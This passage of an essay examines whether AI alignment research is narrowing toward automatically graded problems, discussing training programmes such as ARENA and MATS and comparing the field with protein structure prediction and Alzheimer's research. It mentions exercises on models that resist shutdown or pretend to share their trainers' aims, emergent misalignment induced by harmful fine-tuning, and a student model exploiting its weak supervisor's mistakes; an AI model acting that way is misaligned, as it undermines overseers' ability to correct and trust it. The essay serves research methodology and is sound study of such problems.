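Faster growth in work on automatically graded problems might do harm even if nobody leaves the other problems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, gives one reason in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably not allow an AI's release while it remained unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure to them, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release and so leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even be harmful, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

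In the example with unlimited money, 50 people work on hard problems and do 500 person-years of work in ten years. If rapid progress elsewhere brings the release of a dangerous system forward to the sixth year, they will have done only 300 by then, even though none of them has left for other work.

A problem can be legible, meaning that leaders can understand it, without being gradable. Any minister can understand the worry that a company might lose control of an AI much cleverer than its staff, but nobody has a score for it. Weak-to-strong supervision has a precise score, but few ministers would see why it matters. The lack of a score discourages researchers from working on a problem, while leaders don't wait for a solution if they don't understand the problem. Dai thinks funders and researchers are also likely to neglect problems that leaders can't understand. In *Problems I've Tried to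 Legibilize*, he gives the example of whether AI systems can do philosophy competently, which he considers largely illegible and neglected.

Commenters on Dai's first post objected to his assumption that leaders will wait for legible problems to be solved. One wrote that unsolved alignment problems were already obvious in November 2025, yet leaders had not moved to halt development, and that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless of the research, solving a legible problem prevents harm without speeding up release. Dai's conclusion therefore holds only if leaders wait at least sometimes, and his argument is stronger the more often they do.

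The same commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and suggested that people could deal with most of the philosophical ones after building an AI that allows itself to be corrected. Dai also mentions alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that people may need to solve legible problems first to gain the knowledge and skills for less legible ones. These objections don't apply equally to every problem on Dai's list. For example, Dai lists the need for philosophically competent AI to help with safety research, and people would need that help before they finished building the correctable AI.

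### More results with the same mistake

Uneven growth also affects how much people can conclude from the results. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to be a bigger problem with AI agents than with people, because the agents share weights and training data. A reader commenting on Leike's essay says that human science is trustworthy more because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another than because individuals judge well. This protection would be weaker if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research.

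The effect can be large. Suppose a new model has an even chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes every study, and a dangerous one has a 30% chance of passing each study. If ten independent studies all find the model safe, the chance that it is dangerous is about six in a million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten studies depend on the same false assumption, in which case a dangerous model passes them all. The chance that the model is dangerous rises to about one in 21. Adding 1,000 more studies of the same kind would hardly change it, but a single study that did not depend on the assumption would help a great deal.

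When agents multiply the results on gradable problems, the evidence that a model is safe may grow far more slowly than the number of papers. If the studies share a false assumption, a good theoretical argument showing this could be worth more than all the extra studies, yet it wouldn't raise the agents' scores. According to the comment on Leike's essay, errors also aren't confined to a separate step that people could check. An agent writing ordinary research code decides what to plot and which patterns to flag, and each choice is a small judgement.

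This is a reason to have some research that doesn't share the agents' assumptions, whether or not anyone is being crowded out, but that research could still be graded. Using agents from different companies, or varied tests like the held-out ones in the August study, would also reduce the shared error. Ungraded work has shared errors too, because human researchers read the same forums and attend the same courses.

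### Evidence about people and money

Almost none of the available figures could be used to distinguish crowding out from uneven growth. Kirchner and colleagues' article counts can't be compared with the headcounts in the *Shallow review*, and neither source records whether a researcher's problem could be graded automatically.

The closest thing to a survey is an informal poll described in a footnote to Leike's essay. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. This shows that they valued the tools highly, but not which staff they would give up. A manager might let go of the people whose work AI could do, which would leave a larger share on problems that can't be graded automatically, or might keep those whose output AI had multiplied.

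People who know the field well disagree about its present state. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter guessed that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the central problem. Another, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Both were judging from their own acquaintances, and the first said things might be very different in academia and among trainees. They were also judging how valuable the work was, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to be unreliable on that question.

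Funders hold better evidence, because their records show who applied, what for, who was refused and whose grant they did not renew. They could use these records to calculate the renewal rates that were made up in the example above. If grants for ungraded problems ended much more often, and the holders moved to gradable problems instead of leaving for governance or other fields, Wentworth's mechanism would have direct support. The records would have to include people like Alice, who may never have published anything. Companies could similarly track transfers between teams, which matter more as alignment research moves into the companies that own the agents.

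A survey could also ask researchers what they would work on if they had a guaranteed salary for five years, and compare the answers with their current projects. If most would keep their current projects, funding pressure is not what keeps them on gradable problems, though Carol's kind of avoidance still might. If many would switch, the survey would show which problems they would choose. Asking the same people again a year after they began using agents would show whether easier gradable research had let them spend more time on other problems or kept them on gradable ones.

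Any count of graded and ungraded research has to fix its categories at the start. Deceptive behaviour in models was a conceptual topic until researchers found ways to test for it, and many now study it with scores. Classifying each problem by its current status would record this as a loss to ungraded research, although the researchers had stayed on the same problem and learned how to measure it.

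## Training programmes and the research recipes they pass on

A researcher's early training may affect which problems she later thinks are workable. Many newcomers now learn alignment research in programmes lasting five weeks to about a year. The organisers publish what they teach and whom they admit, and some survey their alumni, though the surveys cover jobs and papers more than research topics.

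### Courses, fellowships and tracks

ARENA teaches the skills people need before they can do research. In the 2026 interpretability week, participants used TransformerLens to study circuits, then went on to linear probes, SAEs and attribution graphs, which map how a model's features influence one another. In the evaluation week, they worked out what threat a test should detect, had a language model generate the questions and ran the test with Inspect.

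MATS, a fellowship that has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, starts fellows on research at once. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and many smaller groups. The current cohort runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. Each fellow receives $19,200 for living expenses, $24,000 for computing and free housing. Fellows who show research potential can apply for another six to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

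The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to spend several months on an empirical project with the company's researchers as mentors. Fellows did some or all of the work in both automated-researcher studies.

MATS now has seven tracks, including theory, biosecurity and founding new organisations, but its guide doesn't list how many fellows are in each. The closest figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's website. It covers summer 2026, when there were five tracks and applicants could select several.

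| Track | Applicants who ticked it | Offers to those applicants | Share of all 126 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 85% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 29% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 16% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 13% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 5% |

Only 19 offers went to people who had not ticked the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 theory applicants who received offers had ticked it too. Some of them may have ended up running experiments.

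### How a paper becomes an exercise

*How ARENA course material gets made* explains how its writer built three early sets of exercises. The writer started from working code, often a notebook released with a paper, reproduced the main results over one intense weekend, and then turned parts of the code into tasks with hints and tests. The piece recommends ending each part with something satisfying, such as a plot.

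A good topic, according to the same guide, is an active area of research that teaches both theory and coding and doesn't need much computing power. The writer left out causal tracing, an influential method for finding which parts of a model matter for an answer, partly because few people were still working on it. Popular topics therefore get exercises, and the exercises train more people to work on them. An unanswered question can't become an exercise of this kind because there is no result to reproduce, so students learn from solved problems, as Kuhn said they do in the older sciences.

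ARENA does update its course as the field changes. In early 2026 its founder, Callum McDougall, released eight new sets of exercises, listed in *New ARENA material*. They include linear probes, which had outperformed SAEs in the 2025 tests, and a new chapter called "Alignment Science". The chapter partly addresses an earlier complaint that the course contained almost nothing about how to align AI systems, with exercises on models that resist being shut down and models that pretend to share their trainers' aims. Three of the chapter's five sets draw on Anthropic's alignment blog, so even trainees who will never work at Anthropic begin with problems that its researchers chose.

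When ARENA asked its 2026 participants what else they wanted, they most often named coding with AI agents, attacks on models, scalable oversight and more on AI control. None of the requests ARENA lists was for mathematical theory. But people who apply for an engineering course are unlikely to ask for theory, so this doesn't show that ARENA put them off it.

### One exercise from start to finish

The first set in the new chapter covers emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area can start to behave badly in general. Experts surveyed before publication found this highly unexpected. Within about a year, the finding had become a standard five-step exercise.

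**Model.** The student needs a model small enough to train cheaply. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, where earlier work had used 32 billion. They could also produce it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + abᵀ

For an input x, the layer's output changes by a(b·x), which always points along a. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million numbers, while the adapter has 10,240.

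**Dataset.** The training examples are conversations in which an assistant gives harmful advice on one subject, such as medicine.

To measure misalignment, the student asks the trained model open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject. In a seminar, Soligo (2025) described using eight questions and 400 answers for each training run, with a language model as judge. Some answers recommended unnecessary surgery for profit or said that women should follow men's leadership. The answers must also make sense, since a model that produces gibberish is broken rather than misaligned. The student learns to write the judge's instructions herself.

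**Intervention.** The student then looks for a direction d in the model's activations that goes with bad answers. She can add it to a healthy model, or remove it from a misaligned one:

adding: x′ = x + αd

removing: x′ = x − (x·d)d

Adding a direction d of length 1 to a model's activation x gives x + αd, where α sets the strength. Removing the direction gives x − (x·d)d. If x is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then x·d is 2, and removal leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, adding a direction made a healthy model misbehave, and removing it nearly eliminated the bad behaviour. The same direction worked on models trained with other datasets, although the researchers warn that the full picture is more complicated.

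In ARENA's final week, participants do a project of their own. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports one such project, in which a team from an earlier round reproduced emergent misalignment, extended the result and tested ways of reducing the effect. Tennant, by then at Google DeepMind, returned to ARENA as a guest speaker in 2026.

The student could now write a new paper by changing the dataset or the size of the adapter, but she would be using the same eight questions. A commenter on the forum version of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* pointed out that a 32-billion-parameter open model gave misaligned answers only 4–5% of the time in the original researchers' tests, and 6% in the replication. The commenter thought the more dramatic early figures depended on hand-picked questions or on making the test resemble the training data. Soligo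 reports much stronger effects with the newer datasets, so the effect itself looks real. But with 400 answers, a rate of 6% has a margin of error of about two points, which covers only chance variation in answers to the same eight questions. Another eight questions might give a quite different rate, and collecting more answers to the first eight wouldn't reveal that.

ARENA does teach some scepticism. In one of its tasks, students work out why a steering experiment failed. This trains them to doubt results the recipe produces, which is a different skill from doubting whether the recipe measures the right thing.

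### What a programme of a few months rewards

In a guide to empirical alignment research that he posted online in 2024, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez advises newcomers to try an idea in the quickest possible way before building anything elaborate. This suits a ten-week fellowship, where a project has to produce something in that time. It is good advice when a quick test exists, as it does for most of the exercises above, but Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's story who spends months learning why her problem is hard, had no such test.

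MATS judges its own success partly by papers, and advertises more than 215 publications in four years. It reports that 75% of the 36 fellows in its 2024 extension phase published results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers. This broad definition could in principle include an account of why an approach failed. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one junior researcher wrote that almost everyone at that stage feels pushed to keep producing papers for longer than is sensible. A defender of MATS agreed that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and hoped to fund some of them for one or two years without a six-month deadline. The longest extension MATS now offers comes close to this.

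Selection begins to reward a record before the programme starts. For the empirical track in summer 2026, MATS had language models grade the applications and combined the grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × m × (research skills) + 0.35 × (technical skills) + 0.15 × (soft skills)

MATS multiplies an applicant's research skills score by 1 if their experience matches the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. Suppose two applicants have the same technical and soft skills. One is an outstanding biologist who scores 90 for research skills, but her experience is distant, so the 90 counts as 54. The other scores 60 but has already worked on the topic, so he keeps his 60 and ranks above her. A mentor with ten weeks to fill may well prefer him. But MATS also says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, and the multiplier works against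 that aim.

Until then, mentors had reviewed their own applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a summary in the same unsigned set of analyses, suggests that the change matters because mentors want different things. Interpretability mentors give a lot of weight to mathematics, while AI control mentors prefer software engineering and soft skills. A single formula has to compromise between these preferences, although mentors still make the final choice. Applicants' publication records were the most consistent predictor of good ratings from mentors. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The test might still be useful, because nearly everyone admitted had done well on it, which would hide any relationship between scores and ratings.

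### Jobs and papers

ARENA surveys participants on the last day of the course. Two surveys cover MATS alumni, one reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) and the other in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which is unsigned and uses answers from 2025.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA, autumn 2024 | 33 participants | 4 had full-time AI safety jobs, and 24 others were applying or planned to |
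| ARENA, summer 2026 | All 26 participants | 6 had full-time jobs agreed, and 19 others were applying or planned to |
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 people, 46% of those from the first four cohorts | 78% were working on alignment |
| MATS alumni, 2025 | 123 people, response rate not given | About 64% of the 106 whose cohorts were analysed had published since |

The six members of the 2026 ARENA group who had jobs had all secured them before the course began. Two others were being considered for jobs they had heard about through attending. Participants' confidence in their interpretability skills rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. ARENA doesn't report which goals they moved toward, so these figures don't show whether the course narrowed the range of research they wanted to do.

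The 2024 MATS figure is uncertain because only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, replied to the survey, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 56 were working on alignment, so the true share could be anything from 36%, if none of the others were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. Alumni who left the field had less reason to reply. MATS now puts the share of its earlier fellows working in AI alignment, transparency and security at 75%. Some alumni do the work that safety researchers worry about, and MATS quotes two who described their jobs as wholly or partly pretraining at Anthropic.

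Even a reliable figure would mostly reflect whom the programmes select. MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of its applicants in summer 2026, and people who get in might well have found a job in the field anyway. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with better research or technical skills, and 30 with a stronger CV. A stronger CV can help someone get a job without making them more skilled, so the programmes may partly decide who enters the field.

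### The dispute about recruits

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth blames recruitment for the field's preference for easy problems. He says university effective altruism clubs have been the main source of newcomers, and that they bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks lack the knowledge to make any headway on the hard problems. He would instead recruit people at about the level of a postdoctoral physicist, who know enough mathematics to try techniques from other fields. He also wants them to form a mostly separate community, so that the existing field doesn't draw them toward easier work.

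Someone replying for MATS said his account of recruitment was quite wrong. They said only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so cohorts had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. They added that in the latest application round, personal recommendations had brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X, introductory courses, the forum LessWrong and a careers site, with student groups only sixth.

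ARENA's recent intake also doesn't fit his description. Twelve of the 26 participants in 2026 had doctorates or were studying for one, in fields that included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Only two were full-time students below doctoral level. However, ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to stay in the field, and it advertises mainly through AI safety channels, so it reaches people who already know what the field works on, whatever their degree.

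The reply therefore answers the claim about student clubs but not the one about hard problems. An experienced physicist may also choose an easy project, especially if she has only ten weeks. Another commenter thought the rarer quality was a willingness to stay confused for a long time, and gave the example of Einstein, who took about ten years to turn his first idea of relativity into a result. If that is right, recruiting physicists would help little unless someone also funded them through long periods of confusion. One physics doctoral student in the same discussion wanted to help with alignment but worried that MATS would lead to the kind of work Wentworth criticises. Other commenters were divided on this. Some said that a fellow can learn from mentors and change direction afterwards, while one said that the pressure to do conventional work continues after the programme ends.

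### Attempts to produce variety

In 2022 Adam Shimi, then at the AI company Conjecture, ran a programme called Refine to produce the unusual ideas that critics think the field lacks. He paid a small group of people for three months to develop conceptual approaches that nobody else was pursuing, instead of assigning them to a mentor's project. He did not run a second cohort. One small group can't show whether the idea was bad or three months was too short. Participants were also in a harder position than the agents in Anthropic's April study, which started in different directions but could use a score to see which ideas were working.

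Other organisers have included theory in broader programmes. Ngo's advanced reading course, Alignment 201, offered a choice of three two-week tracks, including one on eliciting latent knowledge, which is Alice's problem, and one on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to pursue goals. The current outline of BlueDot Impact's alignment course, a popular starting point, has units on scalable oversight, interpretability and governance but none on agent foundations. A critic of the course says BlueDot dropped its unit on the subject. If so, beginners now read a narrower range of work, though a beginners' course has to leave a lot out, and theory may suit later study better.

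MATS's theory track, with up to 36 of the 126 offers in summer 2026, is probably the largest effort of its kind now. MATS alumni also founded Timaeus, which uses a branch of statistics and geometry called singular learning theory to study how models develop during training, and Simplex, which borrows its ideas from physics. Both are counterexamples to the claim that the field only repeats recipes. They also show that a programme that mostly teaches standard methods can produce researchers who move away from those methods, although two examples from more than 500 fellows don't show how often this happens.

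### The comparison nobody has made

Finding out whether the programmes narrow the field would require comparing their alumni's work with that of similar researchers who did not attend. MATS may be able to do this. In summer 2026 its mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer should be alike in most ways. Someone could look up both groups two years later and sort their work by topic and method. If the fellows' work varied less than that of the people on the waiting list, the training would be the likely cause. If it varied equally, any similarity would come from selection or from the field as a whole.

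One cohort wouldn't be enough, because with 63 people in each group and about 30% of them working on a given topic, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Pooling five cohorts of that size would reduce it to about seven. Some people on the waiting list would also join other programmes, so the comparison would understate the programme's effect.

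The comparison would also miss any narrowing that happens before people apply. Accepted and rejected applicants have all chosen from the same list of mentors, and may have spent months preparing for those mentors' projects. Measuring this effect would require finding people with similar interests who never applied, and the programmes have no records of them.

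## Tests that tell productive focus from premature narrowing

If alignment researchers have focused productively, we should expect to see different things than if they narrowed their work too early. The table lists five tests based on these differences. The carry-over test is close to Lakatos's rule that a healthy research programme predicts new facts.

| Test | Productive focus predicts | Premature narrowing predicts | What would count as a result |
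|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Methods that raise the usual score also help with problems the score did not define | The score rises and the other problems stay where they were | A gain larger than chance on a task that people outside the project chose in advance |
| Response | People publish failures, and new projects change within a few years | Nobody publishes failures, or people publish them and carry on as before | The date of the first clear failure, and the method's share of new projects each year afterwards |
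| Baseline | Someone tries the simplest alternative before most of the work begins | The comparison comes after most of the work, or never | The share of papers on the method that appeared before the first comparison |
| Survival | Other approaches keep enough people to train newcomers | They lose people until nobody can revive them | The number of independent groups active on each approach, year by year |
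| Argument | Researchers can write down the steps from their problem to the one that matters, and test the doubtful ones | Steps are missing, or nobody has tested the doubtful ones | A written argument in which critics can identify the weakest step and the evidence for it |

The baseline and argument tests examine people's reasons for committing to a method, so anyone can apply them within a year or two. The carry-over and response tests examine the results of that commitment and may take decades. The survival test shows how hard a wrong choice would be to correct.

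Protein structure prediction and Alzheimer's research have longer and better-known histories than alignment, so they are useful for checking the tests. They can show where a test would have given the wrong answer, but two cases can't validate the tests, especially since one is famous for having succeeded.

### Protein structure prediction, 1994 to 2026

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can take years. In the early 1990s several groups reported that they could calculate shapes from amino acid sequences, but some may already have known the shapes they claimed to predict. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how the biologist John Moult and others set up a blind contest in 1994, the Critical Assessment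 of Structure Prediction (CASP), to find out what the methods could do. Every two years, experimenters provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not released. Modellers submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction.

Since the third round, in 1998, assessors have scored models by a measure called GDT-TS. They lay the model over the real structure and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. A model with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% scores 70, which roughly means it has the overall shape and most of the local structure right. A score of 20 is close to random, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

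Protein modellers used a simple baseline from the first round, which was to copy the structure of a related protein when biologists already knew it. In 1994 they struggled to produce anything more accurate than the best available copy, and physics-based calculations seemed to make the errors worse.

The response test is harder to apply. Assessors announced the failures every two years, but scores hardly improved between the fifth round in 2002 and the twelfth in 2016. A funder who had required progress within a few years would have given up on the field by 2010. That would have been a mistake, because the idea behind the next advance already existed. Kuhn gives a similar example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Newton's theory long gave the wrong speed for sound, and the explanation came unexpectedly from heat experiments done for another purpose. Whether people change what they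 try is therefore a better measure than whether their scores rise. The modellers did well by that measure, because the leading groups were using deep learning in the 2018 round, a year after researchers showed that it could extract much better information from protein sequences.

An old idea ended the standstill. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins should show which parts of the chain are in contact. Modellers had considered this since the first CASP, but for years it worked badly because they examined positions two at a time. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also mutate together without touching. From about 2010, researchers solved for all the pairs at once, which separated most of the real contacts from the indirect correlations.

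CASP helped by giving contact prediction its own category in 1996, according to *3 = 1 + 2*, a review of the field, long before anyone could build a good model from predicted contacts. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best group's precision on contacts between distant parts of the chain rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018. The category probably encouraged people to keep trying, though nobody can show that the idea would have died without it. Contact prediction also shows the weakness of proxies. The best precision in 2020 was 75.1%, almost the same as in 2018, so someone who followed only that score would have wrongly thought the field had stalled again.

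In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 program achieved a median GDT-TS of 92.4. It usually scored above 80 on the hardest proteins, where the next best models scored below 60. Lupas and colleagues attribute part of the gain to training the whole program to improve the final structure instead of intermediate measures such as contacts.

One of the assessors had said that the unknown group must be close to solving the problem or cheating. The assessors' own laboratory supplied a good carry-over test. Lupas and colleagues had failed for almost ten years to interpret their X-ray data for a membrane protein, so nobody could have known its structure. They solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's model. For the same protein, 12 of the 20 best-ranked groups had submitted the output of a single public server, some with small changes, so the ranking made the field look more varied than it was.

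AlphaFold was later put to uses that the score had not defined. Sosnick (2023), in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*, lists predicting how proteins bind to each other, designing new proteins and interpreting blurred experimental images. Sosnick, who had co-supervised Jumper's doctorate, also says the problem attracted DeepMind because it was a huge search, there were more than 100,000 known structures to learn from, and success was easy to measure. DeepMind therefore chose the problem partly because a program could grade it, which is what critics of alignment research complain about. The choice turned out well because the grade was a comparison with the real structure. *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* (Chen) gives this clear endpoint as one reason why prediction suited blind testing.

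The success was also narrower than people sometimes assume. GDT-TS does not measure how a protein folds, how it moves or what it binds to. In the 2024 round, the large majority of methods used some version of AlphaFold, but *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep learning was still no better than traditional methods for RNA. Predictions for single proteins had stopped improving because they already matched experiment about as closely as they could. The most promising results on antibodies bound to their targets came from a group that combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method. Its predictions were still poor in three of the eight cases, and the assessors could not tell how much the older method had contributed.

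CASP's organisers responded within one round. They chose categories for 2026 that cover problems deep learning had not solved, such as antibodies and RNA, and in their call for targets they mainly asked experimenters for structures that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong (CASP, 2026). In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Tianjin came first on immune complexes by running several prediction programs and choosing among their candidates. One of the winners announced this ranking, and it doesn't show how accurate the winning models were.

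### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

People with Alzheimer's disease have plaques in their brains, clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. APM Reports (2019) traces the focus on these plaques to the 1970s, when a few neurologists and leaders of the new US National Institute on Aging argued that mental decline in old age was the same as a rare disease of middle age. They told Congress that with enough money they would soon find a cure. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that amyloid causes the disease and that the other damage and the dementia follow from it.

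Their proposal looked strong on the argument test. *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer’s Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline* explains that biologists had just found a mutation that affected amyloid production, ran in some families and apparently caused their disease. The hypothesis also seemed consistent with everything then known. Few alignment researchers can link their experiments this well to the danger they worry about. But the inherited disease mostly strikes in middle age, and the argument applied to the far more common disease of old age only if the two had the same cause. The leaders of the 1970s had asserted that they did, but this was much harder to check than the genetics.

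Drugs based on the hypothesis did well in animals but badly in people. In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, published a review of antibodies that remove amyloid, covering 17 studies with 20,342 participants, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs ‘probably’ not effective* (2026). The reviewers called the effect on thinking and on dementia severity after 18 months trivial, and found that removing amyloid did not seem to be associated with a benefit patients would notice. HealthDay gives the effect on severity as 0.12 standard deviations. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient did better than about 55% of those on placebo, compared with 50% if the drugs had no effect.

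Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports widespread objections to this result from Alzheimer's researchers, and notes that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had already failed or been withdrawn. Averaging across them could hide a better drug. Critics of the amyloid hypothesis can answer that the failure of most drugs aimed at amyloid supports their case.

The field did poorly on the response test. *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* says that amyloid treatments failed in patients for about 30 years without shifting the main focus of research. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* describes how supporters dealt with awkward results by adding assumptions. In one American study, more than 60% of people over 85 had substantial amyloid but fewer than 10% developed dementia. One added assumption, that amyloid does its damage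 over decades, would explain both this finding and the failed drugs. It has some evidence behind it, since brain changes in families with the inherited disease come 15 to 25 years before symptoms (Guth, 2026). If it is right, testing whether earlier treatment works would take a large part of a researcher's career.

The baseline test can't detect premature narrowing. Drug companies have to compare a drug with a placebo before regulators approve it, so they had the simplest baseline from the start. Knowing that drugs did no better than a placebo didn't make people change direction.

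The result of the survival test depends on what one counts. Scientific American's *It's Time to Shift Tactics on Alzheimer's Disease* says that researchers with other ideas struggled to win grants and publish. Yet *Microvascular Alterations in Alzheimer's Disease* cites a count in which only about 22% of clinical trials up to 2019 tested amyloid treatments. Both could be true, because a trial follows a long period of laboratory work, and a rival drug that reached a trial with little of that work behind it would add to the count without being a serious alternative.

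Guth examined 567 trials and found uniformly negative results whether the target was amyloid, another protein called tau, inflammation or metabolism. If Guth is right, neglecting the alternatives to amyloid may not have deprived patients of a cure, at least not yet. Guth suspects that all the approaches share faults, such as treating people too late and measuring the wrong outcomes. Counting approaches would not reveal this kind of narrowing.

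Only the carry-over test clearly separates protein prediction from amyloid research, and it also took the longest to give a result. Protein modellers needed 26 years to produce models that could generally replace experiments. Someone applying the test in 2014 would have found no method that could do this and might have put the two fields in the same class.

### Three alignment cases

In the table below, "supported" means that the evidence fits productive focus, and "contradicted" means that it fits premature narrowing.

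| Test | Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Safety benchmarks | Weak-to-strong supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Contradicted. SAEs improved on reconstruction but lost to simple methods at detecting concepts, steering models and spotting harmful requests. | Contradicted for single benchmarks. Agents that worked with one jailbreak benchmark barely changed scores on others. With several benchmarks per fault, some gain did carry over. | Contradicted. One of the agents' best methods made results on code worse, and a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear gain. |
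| Response | Supported. Google DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority 17 months after the paper that set off the surge. | No data. Nobody seems to have counted whether researchers stopped using the benchmarks that mostly measure capability. | No data. The reported failures are only months old. |
| Baseline | Contradicted. The first large comparison with simple methods came in January 2025, after the surge. | Contradicted. Researchers had used TruthfulQA and ETHICS for years before Ren and colleagues compared them with general capability in 2024. | Supported. The score has the weak teacher as a built-in baseline, and Wen and colleagues also tuned four published methods. |
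| Survival | Supported. Other people had kept using probes and steering vectors, so researchers could return to them. | No data. Nobody seems to have counted the people who assess safety without benchmarks. | No data. The evidence concerns AI agents, not people. |
| Argument | Contradicted. DeepMind's team improved reconstruction without knowing how good it had to be. | No data. There seems to be no count of safety benchmarks that come with a written argument linking the score to a danger. | Supported. The experiment copies the feature that matters, a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises, though the student has no motive to deceive. |

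All three cases fail the carry-over test for productive focus, but protein prediction would also have failed it for its first two decades, and SAEs have been popular for only about three years. These results are a reason to test more widely, but they are weak evidence that any of the three approaches should end.

The verdict on weak-to-strong supervision is the least secure. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examined models that learn to judge replies from one set of preferences and then face another set. It compared them with a model that had learned from correct labels on the new set, and split the difference in accuracy into two parts:

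loss = [A(correct, new) − A(correct, old)] + [A(correct, old) − A(weak, old)]

A is accuracy on the new set, and the brackets give the labels and the set a model learned from. The first part is the accuracy lost by moving to new data, even with perfect labels, and it averaged 5.22 points. The second part is the extra loss from a weak teacher's labels, which averaged 1.15 points with ordinary training and 0.23 with ANCHOR, the best method in the comparison.

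ANCHOR's gains carried over, since it removed four fifths of the loss that weak labels cause. But about 96% of its remaining loss comes from a problem that weak-to-strong methods don't address. That problem bears more on safety, because a future system would certainly meet situations unlike its training. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) also describes a failure that an average would hide, in which a strong model becomes confidently wrong on examples in its teacher's blind spots, which the teacher is least able to correct.

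The gains that did carry over from work with several benchmarks might still fade. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* does not test whether they last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks afterward. Companies train their models this way, so a gain that disappears during that training would be of little use.

### When the outcome comes too late

Protein modellers didn't have to agree on whether correlated mutations were promising, because they could wait for the results of the next round. Alzheimer's researchers wait longer, but they can eventually find out whether patients get better. In alignment, the final outcome may come too late to correct a mistake, so researchers can run the carry-over test only on stand-ins for more capable systems. They must then rely on an argument that the stand-ins resemble those systems.

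In the case of weak-to-strong supervision, a method would help with future systems if four things were true:

1. People will need to supervise systems more capable than themselves.
2. A small model makes the same kinds of mistake as a teacher that people will make.
3. The method works on the tasks that matter as well as on chat data.
4. The method still works if the student tries to exploit its teacher's mistakes.

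Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, each given that the earlier statements hold. The chance that all four are true is about 13%. Raising the third from 0.7 to 0.9, by improving the method on more kinds of task, brings it to 17%, while raising the fourth from 0.3 to 0.5 brings it to 22%. The third statement is much easier to work on, since a program can grade most of that research, but a field that passes the argument test should have people working on the fourth.

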